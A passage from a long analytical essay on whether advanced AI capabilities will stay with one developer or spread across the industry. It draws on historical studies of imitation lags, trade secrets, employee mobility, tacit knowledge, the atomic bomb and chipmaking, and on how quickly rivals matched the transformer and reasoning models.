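- It may contain cliffs, so that one developer can make a discovery and take over despite everyone's efforts to share.

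He thought AI belonged in the last group. He added that a developer might take part in the exchange for years and then leave, combining what everyone else had published with its own discoveries. A company can also add to its lead without ever taking part, by reading every public paper and publishing nothing.

Much practical advice depends on both claims. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson argued that it was too early to put a lot of effort into the risks of AI because people would know more about the problem later. This is good advice only if AI arrives slowly enough for people to learn from it and outsiders can see what is happening. Gradual progress inside one secretive company would meet only the first condition.

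### The Google memo

*We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI*, a memo by Google engineer Luke Sernau, is the best-known statement of the shared-industry view from inside a leading company. (In investing, a moat is an advantage that protects a business from competitors.) Sernau wrote the memo for colleagues, but it leaked, and the newsletter SemiAnalysis published it in May 2023.

Earlier in the year, Meta had given researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and somebody had quickly leaked them to the public. Within weeks, hobbyists and academics had made the model run on ordinary laptops and adapted it to follow instructions. Some trained a small add-on without changing the original weights, which cut the cost of an adaptation to a few hundred dollars or less. Sernau thought Google's models were still slightly better but that the gap was closing very fast, and that customers would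 not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. He also thought secrecy was a poor defence, because researchers regularly left Google for other companies and took what they knew with them. He recommended that Google work with the outsiders rather than try to stay ahead of them.

The memo was right that outsiders could cheaply modify a good model, but it was less convincing about who could make one. The hobbyists started from weights that Meta had paid to train, and several of the best-known adaptations were also trained on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Their progress would have been much slower if Meta had not lost control of LLaMA's weights.

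By 2025 some prominent people in the industry held partial versions of Sernau's view. That January, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a strong reasoning model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that his company would keep making better models but would have a smaller lead than in earlier years. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, became more cautious about releasing models openly. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), he predicted that open models would win as the free operating system Linux had. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. If the companies that train the strongest open models become more cautious, outsiders will have less to build on.

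### How the 2008 predictions have fared

In 2023 a reader searched the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky for predictions that later events had tested. For each one, the reader asked whose followers would have been more surprised by the outcome.

Yudkowsky judged Cyc, a project to type common-sense facts into a database by hand, more accurately than Hanson did. Hanson thought it was promising and expected serious AI projects to import its contents, while Yudkowsky thought it contained almost no knowledge of the real world. Today's leading AI systems do not use it. Yudkowsky was also somewhat more accurate in expecting AI to arrive before computer copies of human brains, although both men were very unsure about dates.

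The reader also sided with Hanson on three other points. Hanson had expected AIs to be able to use what other AIs had learned, and improvements in method to spread from one system to another. He had also given more weight to hardware than Yudkowsky, who had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. The advances of the following years used far more computing power than such a computer could provide. Overall, the reader judged that Hanson had done a little better, though the sample was small.

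Other readers disputed several of these results. The point awarded on whether AIs would share what they have learned looks especially doubtful. Developers mostly train each new model from scratch instead of plugging in knowledge from an old one. Engineers can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their weights, but generally only if both were developed from the same partly trained model, and competitors' models usually aren't. One model can learn from another's answers, but that falls short of the trade in ready-made knowledge that the two men were debating. On hardware, one reader suggested that if researchers in 2008 had had the transformer paper, they might have got a long way with the machines of the time.

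Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much AI needs accumulated human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that such knowledge matters little. Language models are evidence against this, since they learn from a large part of everything people have written. Hanson had said in 2008 that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and this has held up much better than his hopes for Cyc. AI's reliance on human writing also somewhat favours a shared industry, because much of that writing is on the public internet, where competing developers can collect it too.

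Some of the predictions were too vague to score. Yudkowsky later said that he had expected simple designs to work across many subjects and that Hanson had not, but the reader searched the volume and could not find Yudkowsky clearly saying so. The score deserves little weight, because people who have read the same text still disagree fifteen years later about who was right.

Of Hanson's successes, the prediction about methods is the most useful for the question of ownership. An improvement to the transformer would probably help every company that uses transformers, so a competitor could apply it after finding out what it is. It is less clear what his success on hardware implies about ownership. If capability depends mostly on computing power, a secret method gives the leader less protection, but very few companies can afford to compete. The industry might then share its ideas quite freely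 and still consist of only a few companies.

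## How fast rivals learned new methods in past industries

A secret method gives its owner an advantage only until competitors learn what it is, work out how to use it and start selling their own version. Economists have timed these steps in older industries, mostly in American manufacturing. Competitors typically knew what a company was doing within a year or two, and in most industries they could match even a major advance within about three years. A few methods stayed with one owner for decades, and anyone who expects a single company to keep the method behind transformative AI to itself is predicting another such exception.

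### From leak to competing product

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American companies on how quickly their technical information reached competitors. On average, competitors knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. The companies estimated these times and could not report leaks they hadn't noticed, so the true times may be shorter.

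After rivals hear about a new product, they still need time and money to copy it. In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner compared copying with inventing for 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the north-eastern United States. Mansfield later reported in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that, on average, copying cost about 65% as much as inventing and took about 70% as long. The costs ran from applied research to the start of manufacturing and marketing, and included working around any patent.

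The cost of copying varied widely between products. For about half of them, it was either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the inventor had spent. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the inventor had specialised experience that no patent disclosed. Nobody had yet copied 14 of the 48 products, so the companies that invented them estimated what copying would cost.

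Combining the two sets of figures gives a rough estimate of a competitor's lag. Suppose a company takes 36 months to bring a product to market. A competitor that hears of the project after 15 months and starts work immediately needs 70% of 36 months, or about 25, so it launches in month 40, four months behind. If it waits until the product is on sale, it launches in month 61, 25 months behind. These figures are imprecise because the averages come from different samples, but a competitor's lag may depend more on when it becomes convinced the project is worth copying than on when it hears of it. This partly supports Yudkowsky, who thought people could know about an approach and still fail to see its value.

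Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, got similar answers from a much broader survey. They asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business how long a company in their industry would typically need to duplicate a competitor's innovation and have a significant effect on the market. For a major new process without a patent, the median answer was one to three years in 84 of the 129 lines with usable replies, and less than a year in another 22. For a typical unpatented product, the median was a year or less in 85 lines.

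Patents slowed competitors, but often only slightly. In Mansfield's sample, competitors had copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The companies thought that about half of their patents had delayed the first copy by less than a few months, although about 15% had delayed it by four years or more.

The lag has also shortened over time. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured the time between the first sale of a new product and the arrival of competitors for 46 major products. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. If the products were evenly spread, each twenty-year period would contain only about nine, so one very slow case could change an average considerably. Competitors may also have stayed out of a market because it was small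 or because they lacked capital, even if they knew how to make the product. The figures are therefore better evidence that early leads became shorter than that rivals learned the methods sooner.

Published research seems to spread a little faster than technology. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan used citations to estimate how long ideas took to pass from one company to another. The most common lag averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. Competitors may have heard of an idea long before they used and cited it.

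Whether lags like these would leave one AI developer on its own depends, as Bostrom argued, on how long takeoff lasts.

### What companies relied on for protection

Levin and colleagues also asked the managers how well different methods protected the advantage from an innovation, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). These were the average ratings:

| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
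|---|---|---|
| Patents that prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Lead time (being first) | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Learning faster from production | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Being first mattered more than stopping others from following. Managers trusted secrecy to protect processes more than products, presumably because customers can take a product apart but can't see inside the factory. A language model that customers reach only over the internet is more like a process, because they can't take it apart.

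By the 1990s companies relied on secrecy much more. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 American industrial laboratories in 1994 and asked what share of their recent innovations each method had protected effectively. The laboratories reported that secrecy and lead time had each protected just over 50% of product innovations, and patents ranked last among the main methods. Cohen and colleagues also compared 33 industries with their results in Levin's 1983 survey of managers. The number of industries in which secrecy was one of the top two ways to protect products rose from 0 in 1983 to 24 in 1994. For processes, the number rose from 12 to 31.

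Because the two surveys used different scales and sampled different kinds of company, Cohen and colleagues compared rankings instead of scores and left out smaller companies. The change remained. They did not know what had caused it, though one manager they interviewed pointed out that secrecy is cheap. Their results count against Chief Justice Burger's prediction in the crystal case that hardly any inventor would keep a patentable invention secret.

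A secret can be useful even if it lasts only a year or so, especially in a market where products are soon out of date. This may explain why managers valued secrecy so highly even though information leaked that quickly. Mansfield's data on leaks are also older than the 1994 survey, and companies may have become better at keeping secrets in between.

Profits are less direct evidence of how long innovators keep their advantage. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that producers in the United States captured a "minuscule fraction" of the benefit from new technology between 1948 and 2001. *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, gives Nordhaus's figure as 2.2% of the total benefit to society. Most of the rest went to customers.

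Nordhaus accepted that this might look implausibly low. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, he replied that corporate profits in general had been low, averaging 5.9% a year after tax over about 40 years, close to the cost of capital.

Mansfield's work makes innovation look like a better investment. He and his colleagues studied 17 industrial innovations and found median returns of 25% a year for the innovating company and 56% for society. A company can earn a good return for a few years and still keep very little of the total benefit, because society keeps benefiting for decades after competition has brought the price down.

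Nordhaus's estimate is an average for a whole economy, so a few innovators could have kept far more. It also doesn't show how many companies could make each product, because a single producer that charged low prices to attract customers would also leave them most of the benefit.

### Employees who move

Levin and colleagues asked managers how companies learned about a competitor's technology. Hiring the competitor's research staff scored about 4 out of 7, below licensing the technology (4.6) and doing independent research (4.8 for processes and 5.0 for products). The score for hiring varied widely between industries. When Levin and colleagues grouped the lines of business, hiring scored 5.1 for new processes in a group of 43, where it was the best method, and 2.4 in a group of 19.

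The law affects how easily staff can move. Many American employers have used non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join or start a competing business for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce most of these agreements since 1872, while Massachusetts courts enforced reasonable ones. In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that this difference helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Engineers in California could take what they knew to a competitor or a spinoff, so new methods spread through Silicon Valley. Each company lost some secrets but could hire people who knew those of other companies.

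Gilson compared two places that differed in many other ways, so his argument needed further tests. In 2006 Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates were similar elsewhere in California, which suggests that state law matters, not just Silicon Valley's culture. Outside computing, however, Californians moved no more often than other Americans, perhaps because the law lets people leave but doesn't give them much reason to.

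A legal change in Michigan came closer to an experiment. In 1985 the state legislature repealed an old statute and, apparently by accident, made non-competes enforceable. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming reported in 2009 that Michigan inventors then changed employers less often, relative to inventors in states that had not changed their rules. The effect was strongest for inventors with narrow specialities, who would have found it hardest to get a job that did not compete with their old one.

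These studies are good evidence that non-competes keep people in place. They are weaker evidence about how much knowledge departing employees take with them, because none of them measured how soon the new employer matched the old one's technology. An engineer who leaves a Californian company is also still bound by trade secret law, as the former Harshaw employees were in the crystal case. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the leading AI companies have fewer legal ways to keep staff than companies in most of the industries Mansfield sampled had.

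### Trading and publishing know-how

Engineers can also pass on a method without changing jobs. In *The Sources of Innovation*, Eric von Hippel (1988) explains that they often ask people at competing companies for help, because those people work on similar products and are the most likely to have the answer. Much of the know-how engineers need is too specialised to have been published, and working it out alone can be slow and expensive. Von Hippel found that employees of competing American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap, regularly traded advice about production, even though companies often regard much of this knowledge as a trade secret.

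Suppose two companies each know one useful thing that the other does not. Each piece of knowledge is worth *r* to any company that can use it, plus an extra *d* while only one company has it. If both keep quiet, each gets *r* + *d*. If they trade, each has two pieces but no exclusive one, so each gets 2*r*. Trading is better for both when *r* is greater than *d*.

Each would gain even more, 2*r* + *d*, by taking the other's knowledge and giving nothing back. Engineers who expect to need help again have a reason not to do this.

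Companies will therefore tend to trade small improvements and hold back any discovery that could put them well ahead, because *d* is very large for such a discovery. If AI progress consists of thousands of small insights, as Hanson expected, informal trading should spread much of it. If it depends on one or two decisive insights, companies are least likely to trade those.

Companies in some industries have shared almost everything they learned. The economic historian Robert Allen used the term "collective invention" in a 1983 article on the blast furnaces of Cleveland, an iron-making district in north-east England. Between the 1850s and the 1870s, builders there discovered that taller furnaces and hotter air used less fuel. Someone would build a furnace slightly taller than the last one and tell others how it performed, in conversation or in a paper to an engineering society. No company had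 planned a research programme, but each builder went a little further than the last, and furnaces grew from about 50 feet to more than 80.

In 2004, Alessandro Nuvolari described a similar case, the steam engines that pumped water out of Cornish mines. Mine owners had resented paying royalties to James Watt and his partner, whose patent expired in 1800. From 1811, a monthly publication listed the design of each participating engine and how much water it raised per bushel of coal. Engineers could see which designs worked best and copy them, and they took out few patents. Over roughly the next three decades, the average efficiency of the reported engines about tripled.

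The Cornish mines could be open about their engines because they made their money from copper and tin. A better engine at a neighbouring mine did not take away customers, and many investors owned shares in several mines at once. In the arithmetic above, *d* was close to zero. AI developers, by contrast, sell the performance of the model itself, so they lose customers when a competitor learns to match it. A developer that earned most of its money from advertising or chips would have less to lose by publishing.

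Owners can also sell licenses to their methods, as Bell did with the transistor. In Levin's survey, licensing was one of the better ways to learn about a competitor's technology. The owner chooses who learns the method this way, at least at first.

### Secrets that lasted decades

Henry Bessemer, better known for his steel process, kept his method of making bronze powder secret for more than 30 years. The powder was an ingredient of gold-coloured paint, and craftsmen in Germany made it by hand at great expense. Bessemer invented machinery to make it in the early 1840s. He did not patent the machines, because competitors could have learned from the patent how they worked. He ordered the parts from several workshops so that none of them saw the whole design, and he had his wife's brothers run the factory. Customers could examine the powder closely without learning much about the machines. The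 profits later helped to pay for his work on steel.

The Chamberlens, a family of doctors and surgeons in London, kept a secret for even longer. They began using forceps in difficult births in the early seventeenth century and hid the instrument from other practitioners for about a hundred years. They reportedly carried it in a large closed box, sent others out of the room and worked under a sheet. Jan Palfijn, a surgeon from Ghent, showed a somewhat similar instrument to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in the early 1720s, and forceps became widely known in England in the 1730s. Burger's argument that someone else would probably make the same discovery soon does not fit this case well, since many people attended difficult births and most had good reason to look for a better method.

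In both cases very few people knew the secret, and most of them were relatives who lived on the income from it. The owners also sold something that did not reveal the method. Bessemer sold the powder and the Chamberlens sold their services, much as an AI company can sell a model's answers without releasing the model.

Leading AI companies would find it much harder to limit knowledge to so few people. They employ thousands of staff, many of whom could get well-paid jobs with competitors. A company might still restrict one important method to a small team, but its other researchers could not then use or improve it. The Chamberlens accepted a similar limit, since one family can attend only so many births and they could not train outsiders without giving up the secret.

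### What the averages miss

Most of these samples leave out the best-kept secrets. Mansfield chose products that companies had recently introduced, so the sample excludes methods that a company used only internally or never turned into a product. Agarwal and Gort measured the time until competitors arrived, so they could not include products that nobody ever copied. The average lag for all useful discoveries is probably longer than the published averages, but nobody knows by how much.

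Yudkowsky was also describing an exceptional discovery, so the extreme answers in Levin's survey are a better test of his view than the averages. In 6 of the 129 lines of business, the median answer was that copying a major unpatented process would take more than five years or couldn't be done in time to matter. If the process was patented, this rose to 16 lines. This suggests that such long leads are uncommon but not extremely rare, and that they are more likely in a few industries. Levin and colleagues found that guided missiles and some industrial machinery were very expensive to copy even where patents gave little protection, presumably because the products were so complicated.

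Competitors also needed longer to act on what they knew than the leak figures suggest. *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) examined how quickly companies in four industries adopted twelve important innovations, including new mining machines and steel-making equipment. It generally took more than ten years for all the major companies in an industry to start using one, even though the existence of a new mining machine, for example, was not much of a secret. Companies moved sooner when the innovation was more profitable and required a smaller investment.

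Mansfield found in later work that companies and countries that spent more on research were quicker to use what others had invented. This fits Levin's survey, in which managers rated independent research highly as a way to learn about competitors. To use a leaked method, a company needs people who can understand it, test it and fill in whatever the leak left out. Another leading laboratory would therefore gain much more from a leaked AI method than a company with no research team.

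## What a copier needs besides the idea

EMI, a British company better known for its records, introduced the CT scanner to the United States in 1973. It lost its market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Competitors could easily learn how the machine worked by taking one apart. They also had the means to sell and maintain scanners, which EMI lacked.

The economist David Teece made EMI his main example of an innovator that lost. In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), he argued that who profits from an innovation depends partly on how easily others can copy it and partly on who controls its complementary assets. Complementary assets are what a company needs besides the idea to profit from it, such as factories, distributors and repair staff.

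Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, contrasts the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, which is easy to protect, with the simplex algorithm, which is almost impossible to protect. The algorithm is a mathematical method for finding the best plan within a set of limits, and anyone who reads it can use it. An innovator whose idea is easy to protect has time to build or hire whatever else it needs. If the idea is hard to protect, most of the profit may go to whoever already owns the assets that are hard to get.

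Some assets are easy to get. Most of the equipment for making running shoes suits many products, so a new shoe company can find a factory without giving up much of its profit. But Mazda's rotary engine needed specialised repair shops, and those shops depended on the engine for their business. A company can't quickly buy assets like these, and anyone who already has them is in a strong position to bargain.

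EMI's scanner was much more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, and buyers needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. General Electric (GE) and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had the staff to support it. GE began taking orders in 1976, Technicare had overtaken EMI by 1978, and GE soon overtook Technicare. Godfrey Hounsfield, the EMI engineer behind the scanner, shared a Nobel Prize in October 1979. EMI's losses forced it to accept a takeover that year.

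EMI was also unlucky. In 1977 the US government made hospitals seek approval before buying expensive equipment, which shrank the market severely. Poor servicing may therefore not explain the whole collapse, but GE sold scanners under the same rule and did better than EMI.

When EMI lost control of the CT scanner, the technology passed to a few companies that already knew how to supply hospitals, rather than becoming common property. Teece's account therefore doesn't favour either side of the argument about AI. If a technology is easy to copy, the number of companies that end up with it depends on how many have the scarce assets. Teece thought these assets matter most once an industry has settled on a basic design and companies begin to compete on price and scale. AI developers have largely settled on the transformer, so unless something replaces it, a clever design is less likely to be enough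 on its own.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A competitor with enough money and the right equipment may still lack tacit knowledge. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) studied laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 but kept it classified until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and most of it was already standard in laser laboratories. Someone who had built the simpler version of the laser once could build another in a few days.

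By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, although several had tried. Laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory with a working laser, or by taking on someone who had worked there.

Often the people with a working laser didn't know which details were important. Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* describes how people working from a circuit diagram put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, as seemed natural, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had visited another laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Advice could also be too strict. One laboratory gave others the impression that they had to machine the electrodes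 very precisely, which one of them found impossible. Another British laboratory got its laser to work with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with aluminium banister rail.

Secrecy accounts for some of these difficulties. Laboratories allowed visits, but they sometimes showed only part of the apparatus or answered questions without volunteering anything more. One scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". The most helpful British laboratory was so far ahead of the others that it had little to fear from them.

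Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. The leading British laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. A very capable team can apparently work out much of what it hasn't been told.

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) offers a general explanation of why companies that do their own research make better use of other people's, a pattern Mansfield had also found. It defines absorptive capacity as a company's ability to recognise the value of outside information, absorb it and put it to commercial use. This ability depends largely on what the company already knows.

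In Yudkowsky's argument about secrets, the difficulty is also recognising an idea's value. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, people already working on something similar are the most likely to see the value of a neglected approach, so a developer with such a secret would have most to fear from its closest competitors.

### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the strongest historical case for a concentrated lead, but that lead did not depend on a secret idea. Scientists published the discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939, and physicists in several countries soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. The United States then spent about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, mostly on plants to produce enriched uranium and plutonium. In his discussion with colleagues, Christiano put this at only a couple of per cent of total munitions spending.

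Besides the plants, building a nuclear weapon requires physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, a test site and institutions able to manage a very large construction project, according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing the weapon also took a lot of tacit knowledge. They thought that if design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, states that later wanted the bomb would partly have to reinvent it.

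According to an article in The Independent, the physicists had expected the atomic bomb to be easy to design once they had enough uranium or plutonium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because the job would be too simple. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to solve engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

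| Country | First test | Years after the first US test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | 7.2 |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 |

The Soviet Union had a lot of stolen information. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a post about Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a September 1944 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, mentioned about 3,000 pages of new material. After the war, another physicist found about 10,000 pages in the safes of the Soviet secret police, most of them from classified American reports.

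The bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. But spies could not supply the plutonium, so Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate the plutonium. In 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design. This suggests the stolen bomb design saved them about two years at most, though stolen information about reactors may have saved more.

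Britain's experience is evidence against tacit knowledge having been the main obstacle to copying the atomic bomb. About two dozen scientists from its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some later worked on the British bomb. The Soviet Union relied much more on documents but finished three years earlier, probably because it gave the project far more labour and materials. Britain was short of money and did not formally decide to build a bomb until January 1947.

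Hiroshima also proved to every government that a bomb would work. Within weeks, Stalin turned a fairly small research project into a crash programme. Nobody can say how much time the proof saved, because Soviet spies had already reported on American progress, but it must have made the expense much easier to justify. Something similar happened with the TEA laser. Experts had told the Canadians that the principle could not work, and most British scientists first learned that it did from a short note in *New Scientist*.

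Proof that an atomic bomb was possible was not enough for a country to build one without the other requirements. France and China had that proof in 1945, but they started serious programmes only in the 1950s.

The United States had the bomb to itself for about four years. A lead that long would outlast a two-year takeoff, even if a competitor had thousands of pages of secrets. However, the Soviet Union had to build most of what it needed because nobody would sell it plutonium, whereas an AI developer can buy or rent much of what it needs besides the idea, above all computing power.

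### Chips and the forecast about Nvidia

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including AI chips that Nvidia designs. Engineers elsewhere know in outline how TSMC works, and its competitors Intel and Samsung buy some of the most important machines from the same Dutch supplier, ASML. Intel and Samsung have still had great difficulty matching TSMC.

Chipmaking is hard to copy partly because it takes so many steps. Suppose that making a chip takes 1,000 steps, that one failure ruins the chip, and that failures are independent. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 37% of the chips will work (0.999^1000). If each succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% will. A manufacturer that is only slightly worse at each step may have to make more than twice as many chips to get the same number of good ones. Engineers find many faults by making chips in large volumes,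 so a manufacturer with many customers has more chances to improve.

The example of TSMC supports Yudkowsky's claim that having nearly all of a technology may bring much less than nearly all of the benefit. But it also supports Hanson, since competitors seem to lack many small improvements rather than one decisive insight.

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed whether Nvidia could keep its lead. Christiano said Nvidia sold its chips at about ten times cost, and Yudkowsky asked how such a markup could survive in the competitive world Christiano described. Christiano answered that the market had been too small for the lead to be worth much, since Nvidia had historically sold few chips outside gaming. He doubted the lead would last, because Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, had caught up very quickly.

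Christiano predicted that competition would erode the markup over the coming years and that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and he was willing to use TSMC for the comparison. He admitted that he had lost a similar bet the previous year and had wrongly expected Google to compete harder. Yudkowsky made no forecast, so he can't claim credit for what followed.

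The markup has grown instead. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing what it sold, was about 65% in the financial year to January 2022. In the year to January 2026 it was about 71%, even after a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips that US export rules stopped it from selling to China. These margins imply that Nvidia's average price rose from about 2.9 times cost to about 3.4 times. Christiano's tenfold figure was much too high for the company as a whole, although it may have been closer for particular chips. From the conversation to the end of 2025, Nvidia's share price rose about eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times.

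Most estimates gave Nvidia a large majority of AI chip sales going into 2026. Its market share is hard to measure because Google and Amazon use many of their AI chips in their own data centres instead of selling them.

Christiano was right that a competitor could learn to make good AI chips. Google trains its own leading models on TPUs. But Nvidia still had other advantages. Programmers had spent years writing software for its chips, and it had reserved much of the TSMC capacity that any competitor would need to sell advanced chips in similar numbers. Teece's account explains the outcome better than Christiano's because Teece distinguishes learning to make a product from having everything needed to sell it.

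### What a rival AI developer would need

Meta's Llama 3 gives some idea of how much work remains after a developer publishes its methods. In 2024 Meta released the model's weights with an unusually detailed description of how it trained them. Training the largest version took about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and about 31 million hours of chip time.

Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, has enough chips to provide this much chip time in about six days. At the reported rent of $1.25 billion a month, six days cost roughly $240 million. The comparison is crude because some of the chips in Colossus 1 are newer than Meta's and do more work in an hour. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. Leading developers generally don't publish the cost of their newest models, which is probably much higher. Developers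 also pay for many smaller experiments to decide what to train before the final training run.

Data is a smaller obstacle when it is on the public internet, though some publishers now charge for their text or try to block its collection. Records of how customers use a model are harder to get because a new developer has to attract customers first.

A developer also needs engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Other engineers can read about these failures, but a team that has handled similar ones will probably lose less time.

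Collins's findings may apply less strongly to AI than to lasers. A laboratory copying a laser had to build it from parts, and could get the length of a wire wrong without noticing. A developer that obtains a competitor's training program can run an exact copy, so unwritten knowledge matters less. It would matter more if the competitor published only a description of the method, or if the developer's computers were very different from the competitor's.

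Computing power is probably the largest barrier for a new developer that already has experienced staff, but it doesn't have to favour a single leader. Nvidia can sell to several competing developers and has a reason to want more than one large customer, so its sales help spread the ability to build advanced AI among companies that can pay.

Renting has its own risks. Teece warned innovators that a partner who supplies a scarce asset might learn to imitate them and become a competitor. SpaceX, which owns Colossus 1, already competes with Anthropic. If SpaceX ended the agreement so that it could use the chips for its own models, Anthropic would still have its methods and weights but would have to find another place to run them.

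## How long AI methods and abilities have stayed with one developer

AI developers have usually caught up with one another faster than the manufacturers in the older surveys did. In the best-documented cases, a competitor matched a new method or ability in little more than a year, and more recently in about four months.

### The transformer

Google's researchers made the transformer easy to copy by releasing their code with the paper in June 2017. Google's patent on the design doesn't appear to have slowed anyone down, and a year later OpenAI announced GPT, its first language model to use the transformer. GPT kept only the half of the network that produces text, a simplification that another group at Google had published in January 2018.

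"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, all of whom eventually left Google and took their know-how with them. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, Noam Shazeer co-founded Character.AI, and Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI, where he later worked on its reasoning models. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer and some of his colleagues. Much of that money went to Character.AI's investors, but the deal still suggests that Google valued these researchers highly, even though their most famous idea had already been published.

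Competitors needed longer to learn to build very large transformers. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. The Israeli company AI21 Labs offered an English-language model of similar size in August 2021, and Meta gave researchers the weights of one in May 2022. The wait was similar for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 without explaining how it built the model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on one set of tests, found that Meta's Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), matched GPT-4 more than a year after its release. Some of these delays came from the cost of computing power, so they don't measure secrecy alone.

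### Reasoning models

OpenAI tried to keep more of its next important method private. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, but did not explain how to reproduce the training. It also showed customers only a summary of the steps. One of its stated reasons was competitive advantage, since another company could have trained a model to imitate the full steps. According to the Financial Times, staff working on o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office.

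The Chinese company DeepSeek caught up within 130 days of OpenAI's preview of o1. On 20 January 2025 it released the weights of a reasoning model, R1, with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a hard American school mathematics competition. The finished version of o1, released in December, solved 79.2%.

The method turned out to be fairly simple. The model writes a group of solutions to a problem whose answer the trainers already know, and a program checks them. Leaving aside a smaller reward for correct layout, each right solution gets a reward *r* of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. The training program then calculates

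advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution therefore has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the model's weights so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely. This method doesn't require written examples of good reasoning for the model to copy. DeepSeek trained an early version without any, and its score on the competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

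DeepSeek had published this calculation in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out, so it was already working on something closely related. Other companies were too. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, described one on the same day that R1 came out. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity, since the companies that caught up first already had most of the necessary knowledge. DeepSeek's paper also described two failed approaches, which could save its readers from repeating them.

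After R1 came out, OpenAI was no longer the only developer with the method, but it was still ahead. A month earlier, it had announced results for a stronger successor, o3, which it released in April 2025.

### AlphaFold

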